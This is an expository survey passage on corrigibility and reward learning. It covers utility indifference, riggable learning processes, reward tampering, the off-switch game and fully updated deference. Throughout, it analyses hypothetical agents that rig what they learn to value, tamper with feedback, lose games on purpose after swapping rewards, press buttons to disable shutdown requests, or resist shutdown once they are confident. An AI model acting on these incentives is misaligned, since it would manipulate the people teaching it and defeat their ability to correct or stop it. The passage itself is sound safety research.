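### Choosing for changing selves

Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) is about people whose values change over time, with no suggestion that the later values are more accurate. He proposes that such a person should decide by a weighted average of her past, present and future utilities.

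In the drift example, giving today's and tomorrow's views equal weight yields an average credence of 0.5 in T1. X and Y then tie, and the agent has no reason to pay for a swap. If it gives today's view three quarters of the weight, the average is 0.55. It then buys X when *c* is below 0.1, and keeps X tomorrow if it still uses those weights. But if it gives three quarters of the weight to whatever view it holds at the time, the average falls to 0.45 tomorrow and it buys Y back. The weights on different selves therefore have to stay constant, like exchange rates between theories. Choosing the weights seems to raise the same worry about arbitrariness as choosing the exchange rates.

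Averaging is a poor response to evidence. Suppose evidence lowers the agent's credence from 0.6 to 0.4, and the agent gives its earlier view equal weight. The average is 0.5, so X and Y tie again, and if the agent settles the tie by taking X, the evidence has made no difference. The earlier view deserves no separate weight, because it came from knowing less rather than from having different values. An agent that expects its views to change must therefore judge how much of the change will be learning before it decides whether to average, and people are often badly placed to judge this about themselves.

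### Indifference to change

Designers could instead try to build an agent that doesn't care whether its objective changes. Armstrong describes an agent that maximises one utility function, *u*, until a change its designers have approved, and then maximises another, *v*. The method, known as utility indifference, adds a compensating term to the agent's utility if the change happens, so that the agent gains nothing by causing or preventing it. The term equals the utility the agent would have expected without the change, minus the utility it expects with the change.

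Suppose the change has probability *q*. Write U for the agent's expected value of *u* if the change doesn't happen, and V for its expected value of *v* if it does. Both depend on which action it takes. Before the change, it values each action at

(1 − q) × U + q × (V + U − V) = U.

The probability *q* has dropped out, so the agent has no reason to affect it. The agent won't pay to stop a later self from swapping X for Y, and it won't manipulate its programmers' answers. It also won't pay for good evidence about its objective. *Proper value learning through indifference* treats this as an advantage, because designers can put any positive desire for better values in a separate module and control its strength.

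But V has dropped out too, so the agent plans as though the change will never happen. Suppose that in the drift example the fall in the agent's credence is likely but not certain. The agent then buys X today and buys Y back if the fall occurs, as the myopic agent does.

An indifferent agent will also accept terrible bets. Suppose there is a 50% chance that its designers will retrain it, and someone offers it a bet that wins 1 unit if they don't and loses 10 if they do, with a unit counting the same on *u* and *v*. The expected result is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.5 on both objectives. But the compensating term in the agent's utility function makes up for everything it loses when retraining happens, including the 10 units, so it values the bet at +1 and accepts. It would accept at any odds, even though the compensating term doesn't replace the lost resources.

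In *Corrigibility*, Soares and colleagues (2015) examined utility indifference as a way to make an agent accept a shutdown button. An agent indifferent to the button has no incentive to stop people from pressing it, but also no incentive to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues concluded that none of the proposals they considered met all their requirements.

Designers could prevent the bad bet by fixing the amount of compensation in advance. The agent would then count the 10 units as a loss and refuse the bet. But suppose it later finds an opportunity that is worth 5 more on *u* if it isn't retrained, and nothing on *v*. The fixed compensation doesn't cover the difference, so the agent has a reason to prevent the retraining.

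## Agents that can influence what they learn to value

An indifferent agent has no reason to steer its own objective, but it also has no reason to find out what its objective should be. If designers want it to look for evidence about what to value, they have to make sure that it can't determine the answer through how it investigates. The proof that fixed exchange rates prevent dominated plans made the same assumption, that nothing the agent does changes which theory is correct. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out what happens when this assumption fails. "Online" means that the agent learns its reward function while it is already trying to maximise it, so it can affect the feedback it learns from.

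The agent takes a fixed number of actions and makes an observation after each one. For each complete history *h* of these actions and observations, a learning process gives the probability P(R | h) that the agent has learned the reward function R. This definition is broad enough to cover both careful inference from evidence and an agent that writes an objective on a piece of paper and reads it back.

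Like Dewey's agent, this one scores a plan by the reward it expects under whichever reward function it ends up with. It can therefore raise its score either by doing well on a reward function or by ending up with one that is easy to do well on.

### A child asks a parent

In the paper's running example, a child is deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor. The reward function R_B favours banking and R_D favours medicine. Banking is easier to succeed in, so R_B gives the child 10 and R_D gives it 1. The child can ask its mother or its father and takes the answer as final. The cases below share the same learning process and differ only in what the child believes its parents would say.

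| The child's belief | Chance of R_B if it asks its mother | Chance of R_B if it asks its father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is like a separate coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

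A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine how probable each reward function is, and the agent's history matters only as evidence of those facts. If μ₁, μ₂ and so on are the possible environments, there must be probabilities P(R | μ) such that, for every reward function and every complete history,

P(R | h) = P(R | μ₁) × P(μ₁ | h) + P(R | μ₂) × P(μ₂ | h) + ….

When the parents agree, there are two environments, one in which both would say "banker" and one in which both would say "doctor". We can count R_B as correct in the first and R_D as correct in the second. The child finds out which environment it is in by asking either parent.

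Unriggability is a weaker condition. After a complete history *h*, the agent may still be unsure between several reward functions. Their average, weighted by probability, is itself a reward function,

e(h) = P(R₁ | h) × R₁ + P(R₂ | h) × R₂ + ….

A process is unriggable if, from any point *g* in the agent's history,

the sum over complete histories *h* of P(h | g, plan) × e(h)

is the same for every plan. The agent can then affect how certain it becomes, but not which reward function it expects, on average, to end up with. Armstrong's earlier condition of "conservation of expected ethics" expressed much the same idea. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent that updates by Bayes' rule can't expect evidence about its environment to move its credences in a particular direction.

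An unriggable process can still be influenceable, as when the parents' answers are independent. In one possible environment, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child becomes certain of R_B if it asks its mother and of R_D if it asks its father. Neither answer rules this environment out, so if the child were learning facts about the environment, R_B and R_D would both have to be correct there, which is impossible. The process is still unriggable because the child doesn't know in advance what either parent will say, so it can't favour banking by choosing whom to ask.

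If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its reward function by choosing which parent to ask. Asking its mother scores 10 and asking its father scores 1, so it asks its mother. Armstrong and colleagues remark that this is not really a learning process.

### Giving up reward on every function

So far the child has lost nothing by asking its mother. Suppose now that asking her lowers the child's reward by one unit under both reward functions, and that the child still knows what each parent will say.

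| Action | Value on R_B | Value on R_D | Function it ends up with | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | R_B | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | R_D | 1 |

Asking the father is better on both reward functions, but the child asks its mother because it compares the 9 it would get on R_B by asking her with the 1 it would get on R_D by asking him. It would still ask her if the penalty for doing so were anything below 9. Someone who controlled access to the mother could therefore make the child give up almost nine units of reward for an answer it already knows.

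Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. One plan sacrifices reward to another if, on every reward function the process could select, every outcome the first plan might lead to is worse than every outcome the second might lead to. This test is more demanding than dominance, which compares expected values. It also avoids the dispute about whether to condition or image on a theory, because no assignment of probabilities to the outcomes could make the first plan look better on any of the functions.

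Their Proposition 6 states that if a process is unriggable, the agent's best plan never sacrifices reward with certainty. The proof is easiest to follow with two reward functions. Suppose that plan A sacrifices reward to plan B. For each function, we can pick a number that is higher than anything A could achieve and lower than anything B could achieve. Call these numbers *g*₁ and *g*₂. Because the process is unriggable, the overall probability of ending up with R₁ is the same under both plans. Call it *p*. The value of A is then below

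p × g₁ + (1 − p) × g₂,

and the value of B is above it, so A is not the best plan. The argument fails for the child who knows the answers, because *p* is 1 if it asks its mother and 0 if it asks its father.

A riggable process doesn't always lead to a sacrifice. According to Theorem 7, a process is riggable if and only if we can replace its reward functions with others that make the agent's best plan sacrifice reward with certainty. This relabelling, as the paper calls it, leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a history that selected R_B now selects R_B's replacement. The relabelling must also be affine, meaning that a weighted average of two functions becomes the same weighted average of their replacements.

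For the child who knows the answers, the method used in the proof gives these replacements.

| Action | Replacement for R_B | Replacement for R_D |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 1 | −1 |
| Ask the father | 2 | 0 |

Asking the father now scores one unit higher than asking the mother on both functions. But the child asks its mother, because asking her selects the replacement for R_B and scores 1, while asking the father selects the replacement for R_D and scores 0.

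The theorem locates the fault in the learning process, since some set of reward functions would always expose it. It doesn't show that an agent with a riggable process will sacrifice anything on the reward functions it actually has. If there were no penalty for asking the mother, the child would rig its learning and lose nothing on either function. The replacement functions that expose the fault can also be very unlike anything a designer would want. Still, a designer who relies on a riggable process has to check the particular reward functions, which is difficult when the process is meant to find out what they should be.

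### Manipulation that leaves the average unchanged

Proposition 6 rules out only losses that are certain on every reward function. Armstrong and colleagues give an example in which an unriggable process goes badly wrong without such a loss. An agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss will decide its side. On heads it plays white with reward function R_white, which is 1 if white wins and 0 otherwise. On tails it plays black with reward function R_black = 1 − R_white. Before the toss, the agent can take an action that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides.

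The process is unriggable, because the agent has an even chance of ending up with R_white whether or not it makes the swap. But after the swap it gets its reward when its opponent wins, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Suppose it would win half its games if it tried to win, and could lose all of them if it tried to lose. Making the swap then raises its expected score from 0.5 to 1.

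Checking for dominance doesn't reveal the manipulation either, because R_white and R_black always add up to 1, so no plan can be worse than another on both. The swap is a problem because it changes which function goes with which side, and the average doesn't reflect that change.

By Theorem 4, unriggable and uninfluenceable processes are nevertheless almost equivalent. Given an unriggable process, we can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every complete history, provided we may enlarge the set of possible environments. The agent's optimal behaviour is the same under both because the value of a plan depends only on these averages.

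For the child whose parents answer independently, the construction assigns a reward function to each of the four environments.

| Environment | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Both would say "banker" | 1.5 × R_B − 0.5 × R_D |
| Both would say "doctor" | 1.5 × R_D − 0.5 × R_B |
| They would disagree (two environments) | 0.5 × R_B + 0.5 × R_D |

If the mother says "banker", the child doesn't know what its father would have said, so it averages the first and last rows and gets R_B. The other three answers work out the same way. So we can describe the child as learning a fact about its environment, although the fact is now which of these odd mixtures is correct.

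To make the construction work in the chess example, we have to add coins that would land heads without the swap and tails with it, or the reverse. An ordinary coin lands the same way whether or not the agent makes the swap, so if we allowed only ordinary coins, heads would have to make both R_white and R_black correct. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the paper, acknowledges that the set may need to include "impossible" environments.

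This makes Theorem 4 less reassuring than it sounds. The theorem preserves the chess agent's behaviour, so the agent still makes the swap and loses on purpose under the constructed process. An agent can satisfy the formal definition of learning about the world even when nobody would recognise the facts it is supposedly learning about.

### Learning what one would have been told

We can make any learning process uninfluenceable by having the agent learn what the process *would have* selected if the agent had followed some default plan. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an envelope. If we tell an agent to maximise the reward function that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can't influence which function that is. If we tell it to maximise the function that will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write one itself. But we could tell it to maximise the function that would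 have been there in an hour if we had never switched the agent on. It could still put its own message in the envelope, but it would learn nothing from this about what would otherwise have been there.

Formally, the designers choose a default plan and define the probability of each reward function in environment μ as

P(R | μ) = the sum over complete histories *h* of P(h | default plan, μ) × P(R | h).

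The agent's actual behaviour doesn't appear on the right-hand side. The agent can follow any plan, and its history matters only as evidence about μ. In the chess example, the default could be to leave the reward functions alone. If the coin lands heads, R_white is then correct whatever the agent does, so the agent gains nothing from the swap and tries to win.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this remedy in a version of the child's problem on a four-by-three grid. The agent starts one square east of its father and two squares west of its mother, with a pile of money one square to the north and a stethoscope one square to the south. Collecting the money adds 10 to R_B, collecting the stethoscope adds 1 to R_D, and every move subtracts 0.1 from both. The first parent the agent visits determines which function it has. If it visits neither, it gives each function a weight of one half.

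The experiment compared a standard agent, which used this process unchanged, with a counterfactual agent, whose default plan was to go straight to its mother. Both used Q-learning, with 1,000 training runs per set-up. The table gives each agent's best plan and the value of that plan. "True" values use the reward function the mother would have named.

| What the parents would say | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
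|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits its mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking: 4.9 by its own reckoning, −0.1 true | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| Four combinations equally likely | Asks its father and obeys: 5.2 by its own reckoning, 2.45 true | Asks its mother and obeys: 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks its father and obeys: 5.2 | Asks its father and obeys: 5.2 |

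In the first case, both agents know what the mother will say. The standard agent visits her anyway, because its learning process selects R_B only if her answer is in its history. The trip takes four extra moves and lowers the reward by 0.4 under both reward functions, so the agent sacrifices reward with certainty.

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking them. Until it asks, it values the money at half of 10, less 0.1 for the move. After asking, it could earn only the smaller reward for the stethoscope. The follower of My Favourite Theory who paid not to hear a paper also refused evidence, but she did so because she judged it by the theory she already favoured. The gridworld agent has no favourite objective and already knows what the parents would say. It refuses to ask because their answer would commit it to a less rewarding objective.

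When the parents' answers are independent, the standard agent asks its father because he is nearer. He agrees with the mother half the time, and the agent then gets 9.7 or 0.7. Otherwise it collects the wrong object and gets −0.3. The average is

1/4 × 9.7 + 1/4 × 0.7 + 1/2 × (−0.3) = 2.45.

The counterfactual agent makes the longer trip to its mother and gets 9.5 or 0.5, an average of 5.0. When the parents always agree, it also asks its father, because it can learn her answer from his.

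All these values can be checked by hand. The experiments cover only 36 combinations of position and belief, so they provide little evidence about how a large system would behave. But they show that an ordinary learning algorithm can find such plans by trial and error, without anyone programming it to manipulate its teachers.

### The costs of the counterfactual remedy

The comparison between 2.45 and 5.0 depends on the default plan. The designers' default sends the agent to its mother, which makes her answer correct by stipulation. If the default had been to visit the father, the standard agent in the third case would have asked the right parent, and its 5.2 would have been a true value. If the default had been to ask nobody, the counterfactual agent would have stayed evenly divided between the two functions whatever anyone told it, and would have taken the money in every case. The remedy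 prevents the agent from choosing whom it learns from, but the designers must still choose a good default.

A second drawback is that people can no longer freely revise the process while it is running. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a process that people can modify along the way will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent can influence their decisions. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process therefore have to settle much of it in advance. They may even have to define "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine to tell whether it has asked a parent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and change.

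The paper's appendix offers an algebraic way to make a process unriggable, which adds a correction to the reward function whenever an action would shift the average. Suppose an agent has R₁ if it asks nothing, and an even chance of R₁ or R₂ if it asks. If asking nothing is the default, the average after asking must also be R₁. The correction that achieves this is (R₁ − R₂) ÷ 2, so an answer of "R₁" leaves the agent with

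1.5 × R₁ − 0.5 × R₂,

and an answer of "R₂" leaves it with an equal mixture of the two. An agent told to pursue R₁ would then have a reason to reduce R₂ as well, which nobody asked for. If R₁ rewards baking cakes and R₂ rewards growing flowers, it would give up some cake to destroy flowers.

### Uninfluenceable but wrong

A learning process can select the wrong objective even if nobody can influence it. *Learning and manipulating learning* gives the example of an AI that has to find out whether people prefer cake or death. It can ask either of two guards, one who tells the truth and one who lies. If it asks a guard at random and takes the answer as true, its process is sound by the formal standard but picks the wrong objective half the time. The AI learns a fact about the world, namely what that guard says, but this fact is a poor guide to what people want.

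A more careful procedure looks like ordinary enquiry but is still riggable, because the AI controls when the enquiry counts as complete. The AI investigates until it is 99 per cent sure which guard is truthful, then asks him and accepts his answer. Suppose it is 98 per cent sure that the red guard is truthful, expects him to say "cake", and could do much better at maximising death than cake. It then has a reason to stop investigating before it reaches 99 per cent. If it is powerful enough, it could take control of the guard and force him to say "death" before it finishes investigating.

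A commenter on the post who has published related work thinks this mathematical approach is "most likely a dead end". He imagines a reward function that measures how much the agent's human teacher smiles, and a learning process that always selects that function. The agent can't influence which function is selected, so the process is unriggable and, by Armstrong and colleagues' definition, also uninfluenceable. But the agent has a strong incentive to make the teacher smile, for instance by drugging the teacher.

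The objection is correct, but it concerns which objective the agent has, while the theorems concern whether the agent can change its objective. An agent simply programmed to maximise smiles would have the same incentive. The objection does show that protecting a learning process from influence is not enough to protect the people who take part in it. The commenter also worries about designers who assume that a learning process is uninfluenceable when it is not. If people's answers depend on what the agent does, an agent built to believe otherwise must hold some strange beliefs about its environment, and may behave inefficiently or unsafely as a result.

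### Causal diagrams of feedback tampering

The commenter would prefer a model that separates the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses causal influence diagrams to separate the parts of the problem. In these diagrams, squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds represent its rewards, circles represent everything else, and arrows show causal influence. The agent can have a reason to influence something in order to get reward only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward.

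In an ordinary design, one such chain runs from the agent's action, through the reward function installed at the next step, to the reward. The agent may therefore gain by tampering with the function or with the feedback that trains it, and Everitt and colleagues call the second of these feedback tampering. A diagram can prove that an incentive is absent but not that one is present, since an arrow means only that an effect is possible. Diagrams also can't distinguish all of Armstrong's cases. The child whose parents answer independently has the same diagram as the child who knows that they will disagree. In both cases the choice of parent affects the reward function, but only the child who knows that the parents will disagree can rig the result.

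Everitt and colleagues compare several agent designs in a gridworld containing rocks and diamonds. The user wants the agent to bring diamonds to a goal area, but the installed reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. Walking past the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1.

| Design | What the agent maximises | Behaviour |
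|---|---|---|
| Standard | Reward from whichever function is installed at each step | Makes both rewards positive and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current function, foreseeing changes | The present function, knowing that later functions will guide later actions | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Current function, ignoring changes | The present function, as if it will never change | Neither avoids the user nor uses the tiles, and collects diamonds |
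| Direct learning | The function the user intends, with feedback as evidence | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual | The function that would have been installed under a default plan | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a standard reward maximiser has an incentive to rewire its reward even when it is uncertain about its environment, if rewiring guarantees it more at every later step than any legitimate reward would.

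The agent that foresees changes behaves like the sophisticated agent that paid to stop its credences from drifting. The agent that ignores changes resembles an indifferent agent, and likewise fails to plan for a change it can predict. With either direct or counterfactual learning, the agent can plan for several objectives it might turn out to have, which may make it more careful about side effects.

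In the diagram for direct learning, no arrow leads from the agent's actions to the function the user intends. The agent's actions can affect the feedback, but feedback affects rewards only by informing what the agent does next. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. This result holds if the feedback doesn't otherwise affect the world, provides information only about the user's intentions, and isn't something the agent gets rewarded for. This is considerably better for the user than rigging, but an agent seeking informative answers might still interrogate people forcefully to get them.

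Direct learning also requires designers to specify how feedback depends on what the user intends. The agent can't learn this relationship from experience, because it never observes the user's intended function. If the designers get the relationship wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. Counterfactual agents don't need this specification, but they have to predict how people would have behaved under the default plan. They may also ignore corrections. For example, if an agent causes an accident and its users rewrite its objective in response, the agent has no reason to adopt the new objective, because neither the accident nor the rewriting would have happened under the default plan.

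Everitt and colleagues call a process uninfluenceable when its expected output is the same whatever the agent does, a condition Armstrong and colleagues call unriggable. Everitt and colleagues also discuss a separate problem, in which an agent leaves its reward function unchanged but gives it misleading inputs, for example by taping pictures of diamonds to its own camera.

### Agents that accept revision

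Everitt and colleagues suggest combining two of their designs to keep the learning process open to revision. The agent would learn its objective by an uninfluenceable process but would ignore the possibility that people might change that process. It would then have no reason to resist such a change. If the learning went wrong, the users could replace the process with one that always returns the function currently installed.

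Later work limits how far ahead the agent looks. In *MONA* (2025), the agent maximises only the reward for its current step, which includes an overseer's approval based on where that step is likely to lead. Using the same kind of diagram, the paper proves that this agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner has an incentive to control all of them. The MONA agent therefore gains nothing by influencing the approval it will get for later steps, though it can still gain by influencing the approval for its current step.

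*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a way to modify almost any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates sent through approved channels. In the paper's example, an agent heading for a target must cross a square that may trigger a request to shut down, and a button elsewhere disables such requests. The agent would ordinarily refuse the request. If its designers forbid refusal, it detours to press the button. If they reward it for accepting, it crosses the square repeatedly to trigger more requests.

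Hudson first lets the agent refuse any update without penalty, so it never gains by making a detour to the button. He then scores each action by the value it would have under the original goal if the agent refused, whether or not it does refuse, and adds a small bonus for accepting. Suppose going straight to the target is worth 10 if the agent refuses to shut down, and pressing the button first is worth 9. With a bonus of 0.1, going straight there and accepting any request scores 10.1, more than any alternative. The bonus doesn't depend on whether a request arrives, so the agent doesn't try to trigger one. Because the agent considers only this immediate reward, it has no reason to protect its goal for later.

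Hudson proves that the method does not reduce performance before an update is requested, provided that agents with different goals produce the same outcomes when they take the same actions. The method also produced the intended behaviour in gridworlds. In another experiment, instructions based on it made language models much less likely to disguise their reasoning from a monitor that could shut them down.

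Hudson's method addresses the problem that Armstrong and colleagues left open, but in a different way from uninfluenceable learning. His agent values each action as though it will keep its present goal, so it can't raise its score by steering people towards giving it an easier goal. For the same reason, it doesn't prepare for a correction it expects. It also won't seek out a correction unless its original goal gives it a reason to, whereas the direct learner in the gridworld goes to the user as soon as it can. Hudson notes that his method doesn't discourage the agent from blocking updates when doing so wouldn't lower its score, so designers have to make sure that interfering with the update channel always lowers the score at least slightly.

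## Learning objectives from people

Hudson's agent accepts corrections but has no reason of its own to ask for them. An agent does have a reason to ask if it is trying to satisfy a particular person's preferences and is unsure what they are. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation as a game between a person and a machine, and this kind of game is now usually called an assistance game.

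### The assistance game

At the start of the game, a reward parameter θ is drawn at random, which determines how much each outcome is worth. Only the person sees θ, but both the person and the machine know the distribution it was drawn from. They then act, each seeing what the other does, and both receive the reward that the true θ assigns to the result.

The child who asked its mother because she would say "banker" could raise its score by changing which reward function it ended up with. In an assistance game, the score always depends on θ, a fact about the environment that the machine cannot change. Learning about θ is therefore uninfluenceable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense. If the machine forces the person to say "banker", it learns that force works but learns nothing about θ.

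Because they share a reward, the person also has a reason to teach. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the machine makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.54, but the machine starts out treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If the person considered only her own output, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.08. The machine would conclude that θ is above 0.5, with an average of 0.75, and make 90 paperclips, worth 48.6. If they have agreed that one of each means the two values are roughly equal, she can make one of each. Her own output is then worth 0.08 less, but the machine makes 50 of each, worth 50.

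This works only if the person knows θ and θ stays the same throughout. The machine's prior must give some probability to the true value, and the machine must have a correct model of how the person's behaviour depends on θ. The reward function must also put every value of θ on a common scale, which assumes an answer to the exchange-rate problem.

Recent work keeps much of this structure. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the person and the machine still share a prior, so the person can work out what the machine believes and act accordingly. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the two learn their policies over repeated rounds and compares their total reward with a fixed fraction of what the best joint policy would have earned.

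*AssistanceZero* (2025) addresses the problem of scale with a building game like Minecraft that has about 10^400 possible reward parameters. Earlier experiments had about ten or fewer, often in small gridworlds with goals such as collecting lemons. The game is a much better test of whether a machine can work out a complicated goal. But it measures how well the machine does on the intended goal, and a machine that failed at it would not necessarily have lost value on every candidate goal. It also does not test what happens when the assistant can change the goal, because the game has a single shared reward function.

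### Deferring to someone who makes mistakes

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether a machine in this position would let a person switch it off. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the machine off.

Suppose the machine assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to the person and 0.4 to it being worth −8. The table shows the value of each choice.

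| Choice | If the action is worth +10 | If it is worth −8 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −8 | 2.8 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to someone who never errs | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to someone who errs with probability *q* | 10(1 − *q*) | −8*q* | 6 − 9.2*q* |

Deferring to someone who never errs is worth 6 because she stops the action in exactly the cases where it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the machine is unsure whether the action is good or bad. This is true even if the machine is 99 per cent sure the action is good, although deferring then gains it less.

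If the person sometimes errs, deferring is best only while 6 − 9.2*q* is above 2.8, or equivalently while *q* is below about 0.35. A machine that is certain of the action's value gains nothing by deferring, so any chance of a harmful error is enough reason for it not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car already has its destination and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

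A constant error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead consider a person who errs less when more is at stake. She lets an action of value U go ahead with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where a larger β means less reliable judgement. If β is 5, she wrongly stops the good action 12 per cent of the time and wrongly allows the bad one 17 per cent of the time. Deferring is then worth about 4.75. If β is 15, these rates rise to 34 and 37 per cent, and deferring is worth about 2.78, just less than acting.

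When *q* is between 0 and 1, no choice in the table is worse than another in both columns. So a machine that stops deferring because the person errs too often has not chosen a dominated plan. It does better than a deferring machine if the action is good and worse if the action is bad.

A machine can have reason to act without asking its user even if she rarely makes mistakes. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes a machine deciding whether to book a hotel for its user. In its model, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. The expected value is 40 if it books at once and 40.5 if it defers to a user who never errs. If she gives the wrong answer with probability *q*, the expected value of deferring is 40.5 − 41*q*, so the machine books without asking if her error rate is above about 1.2 per cent. For any positive error rate, we can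 construct a similar case by making the machine confident enough that the booking is good for her.

Neth points out that deferring differs from learning because it commits the machine to doing what the person says, so the machine can refuse to ask without contradicting Good's theorem about free information. Suppose *q* is 0.4 in the example with +10 and −8. If the machine could hear the answer and then choose freely, a "no" would lower its credence that the action is good from 0.6 to 0.5. Acting would still have an expected value of 1, so the machine would be willing to listen but would act whatever the person said.

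A mistaken prior makes this worse. Suppose *q* is 0.1 and the designers give the machine a credence of 0.95 that the action is good, when the evidence supports only 0.6. The machine calculates that acting is worth 9.1 and deferring 8.51, so it acts. At the correct credence, acting is worth 2.8 and deferring 5.08. Deference was appealing partly because designers would not have to specify people's preferences correctly in advance but, as Neth argues, specifying the right prior may be just as hard.

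Designers could try to make the machine more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty gave it a stronger incentive to wait but made it worse at picking a good action to propose, especially when it had more actions to choose from. Too little uncertainty is also a risk. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), unless a person is fully rational, a machine that learns her utilities from her signals will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about those utilities.

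Neth also questions whether a real machine would satisfy Good's assumptions. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, and a machine that is uncertain whether it will update correctly can rationally refuse free information. A machine that gives special weight to the worst case can also prefer not to learn, because evidence is sometimes misleading. Designers might want this kind of caution, but it would remove the guarantee that the machine prefers to learn what people want.

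### Errors outside the machine's uncertainty

The machine can learn only about what its model treats as uncertain. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) gives an example in which one wrong sign in the reward function removes the machine's incentive to obey. The machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. The person knows θ and tells the machine what to do, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the programmers gave the machine the formula 2 + 52θ by mistake.

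By the mistaken formula, the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Either is more than 1, so the machine takes the risky action whatever the person says. It also ignores an instruction to shut down along the way. With a probability of 5 per cent, the formula is wrong and θ is 1, and the person loses 50. Even if everything goes perfectly otherwise, the machine's expected value to her is

0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

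The faulty machine's choice is the best one for both values of θ that it considers. The choice therefore passes the dominance test, which uses only objectives the machine gives some credence. It causes a loss only under the intended objective, which the machine doesn't consider.

Carey then supposes that the programmers hard-code the machine to obey a shutdown instruction. The person can now order the safe action and shut the machine down if it disobeys, a policy with an expected value of 0.9. But if the faulty version of the machine finds a route on which the button doesn't work, it takes that route. Utility indifference, which compensates the machine for being off, produces fragile results here. In one of Carey's versions, the machine accepts shutdown if avoiding the button would leave it slightly worse off, and avoids the button if doing so would leave it slightly better off.

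*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) finds a less extreme version of the problem. A robot with a perfect model of what a person wants can always do better than one that obeys blindly. But if its model leaves out a feature she cares about, it obeys her less than it should. Adding irrelevant features makes it more obedient, so the paper recommends a model that is too complex over one that is too simple. The paper also proposes a way to check the model. A robot that estimates preferences by maximum likelihood should nearly always obey its first order, so if it would disobey, its model may be missing something.

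### When the machine has learned enough

The off-switch game has a single decision, and the person's response is the machine's only source of information about what she wants. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* considers a machine with more time, which could prevent its shutdown, learn everything it can about people's preferences, and then act on what it has learned without needing to defer to anyone.

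Suppose two objectives remain, each with probability 1/2. The machine can score 10 on either one, but only by scoring 0 on the other. People know which objective is correct and can score 6 on it themselves.

| Course of action | If the first is correct | If the second is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Pursue the first objective now | 10 | 0 |
| Shut down and leave it to people | 6 | 6 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn which is correct, then pursue it | 10 | 10 |

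If the machine had only the first two options, it would shut down, since guessing has an expected value of 5. The third option is better than shutting down on both objectives, so it dominates accepting shutdown. This assumes that learning is quick and reliable and that resisting people does not reduce the value achieved on either objective.

Making the objectives impossible to learn about doesn't help, because a machine that can't learn from people's behaviour which objective is correct has no reason to leave the decision to them. Arbital argues that the machine will then average the remaining objectives and pursue the average as if it were a known goal. A sufficiently capable machine would also foresee this at the start, and could begin resisting shutdown before it had learned anything.

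Some defenders of assistance games reply that this is how a good assistant should behave. If the correct objective is among the candidates and the machine interprets people correctly, it stops deferring only once it knows what they want. A person who tries to switch it off at that point is making a mistake. Arbital accepts this conditional claim but doubts that anyone knows how to write a prior that would lead to the right objective.

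The reply works only if the designers got the prior and the model of human behaviour right, but people want an off switch mainly in case the designers got something wrong. In Carey's example, the faulty machine's formula contains the wrong sign, so more evidence wouldn't help and nothing the person does can correct it. Deference based on uncertainty can protect people when the machine lacks knowledge, but it offers little protection when the machine misinterprets what it learns.

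### People who mislead the machine

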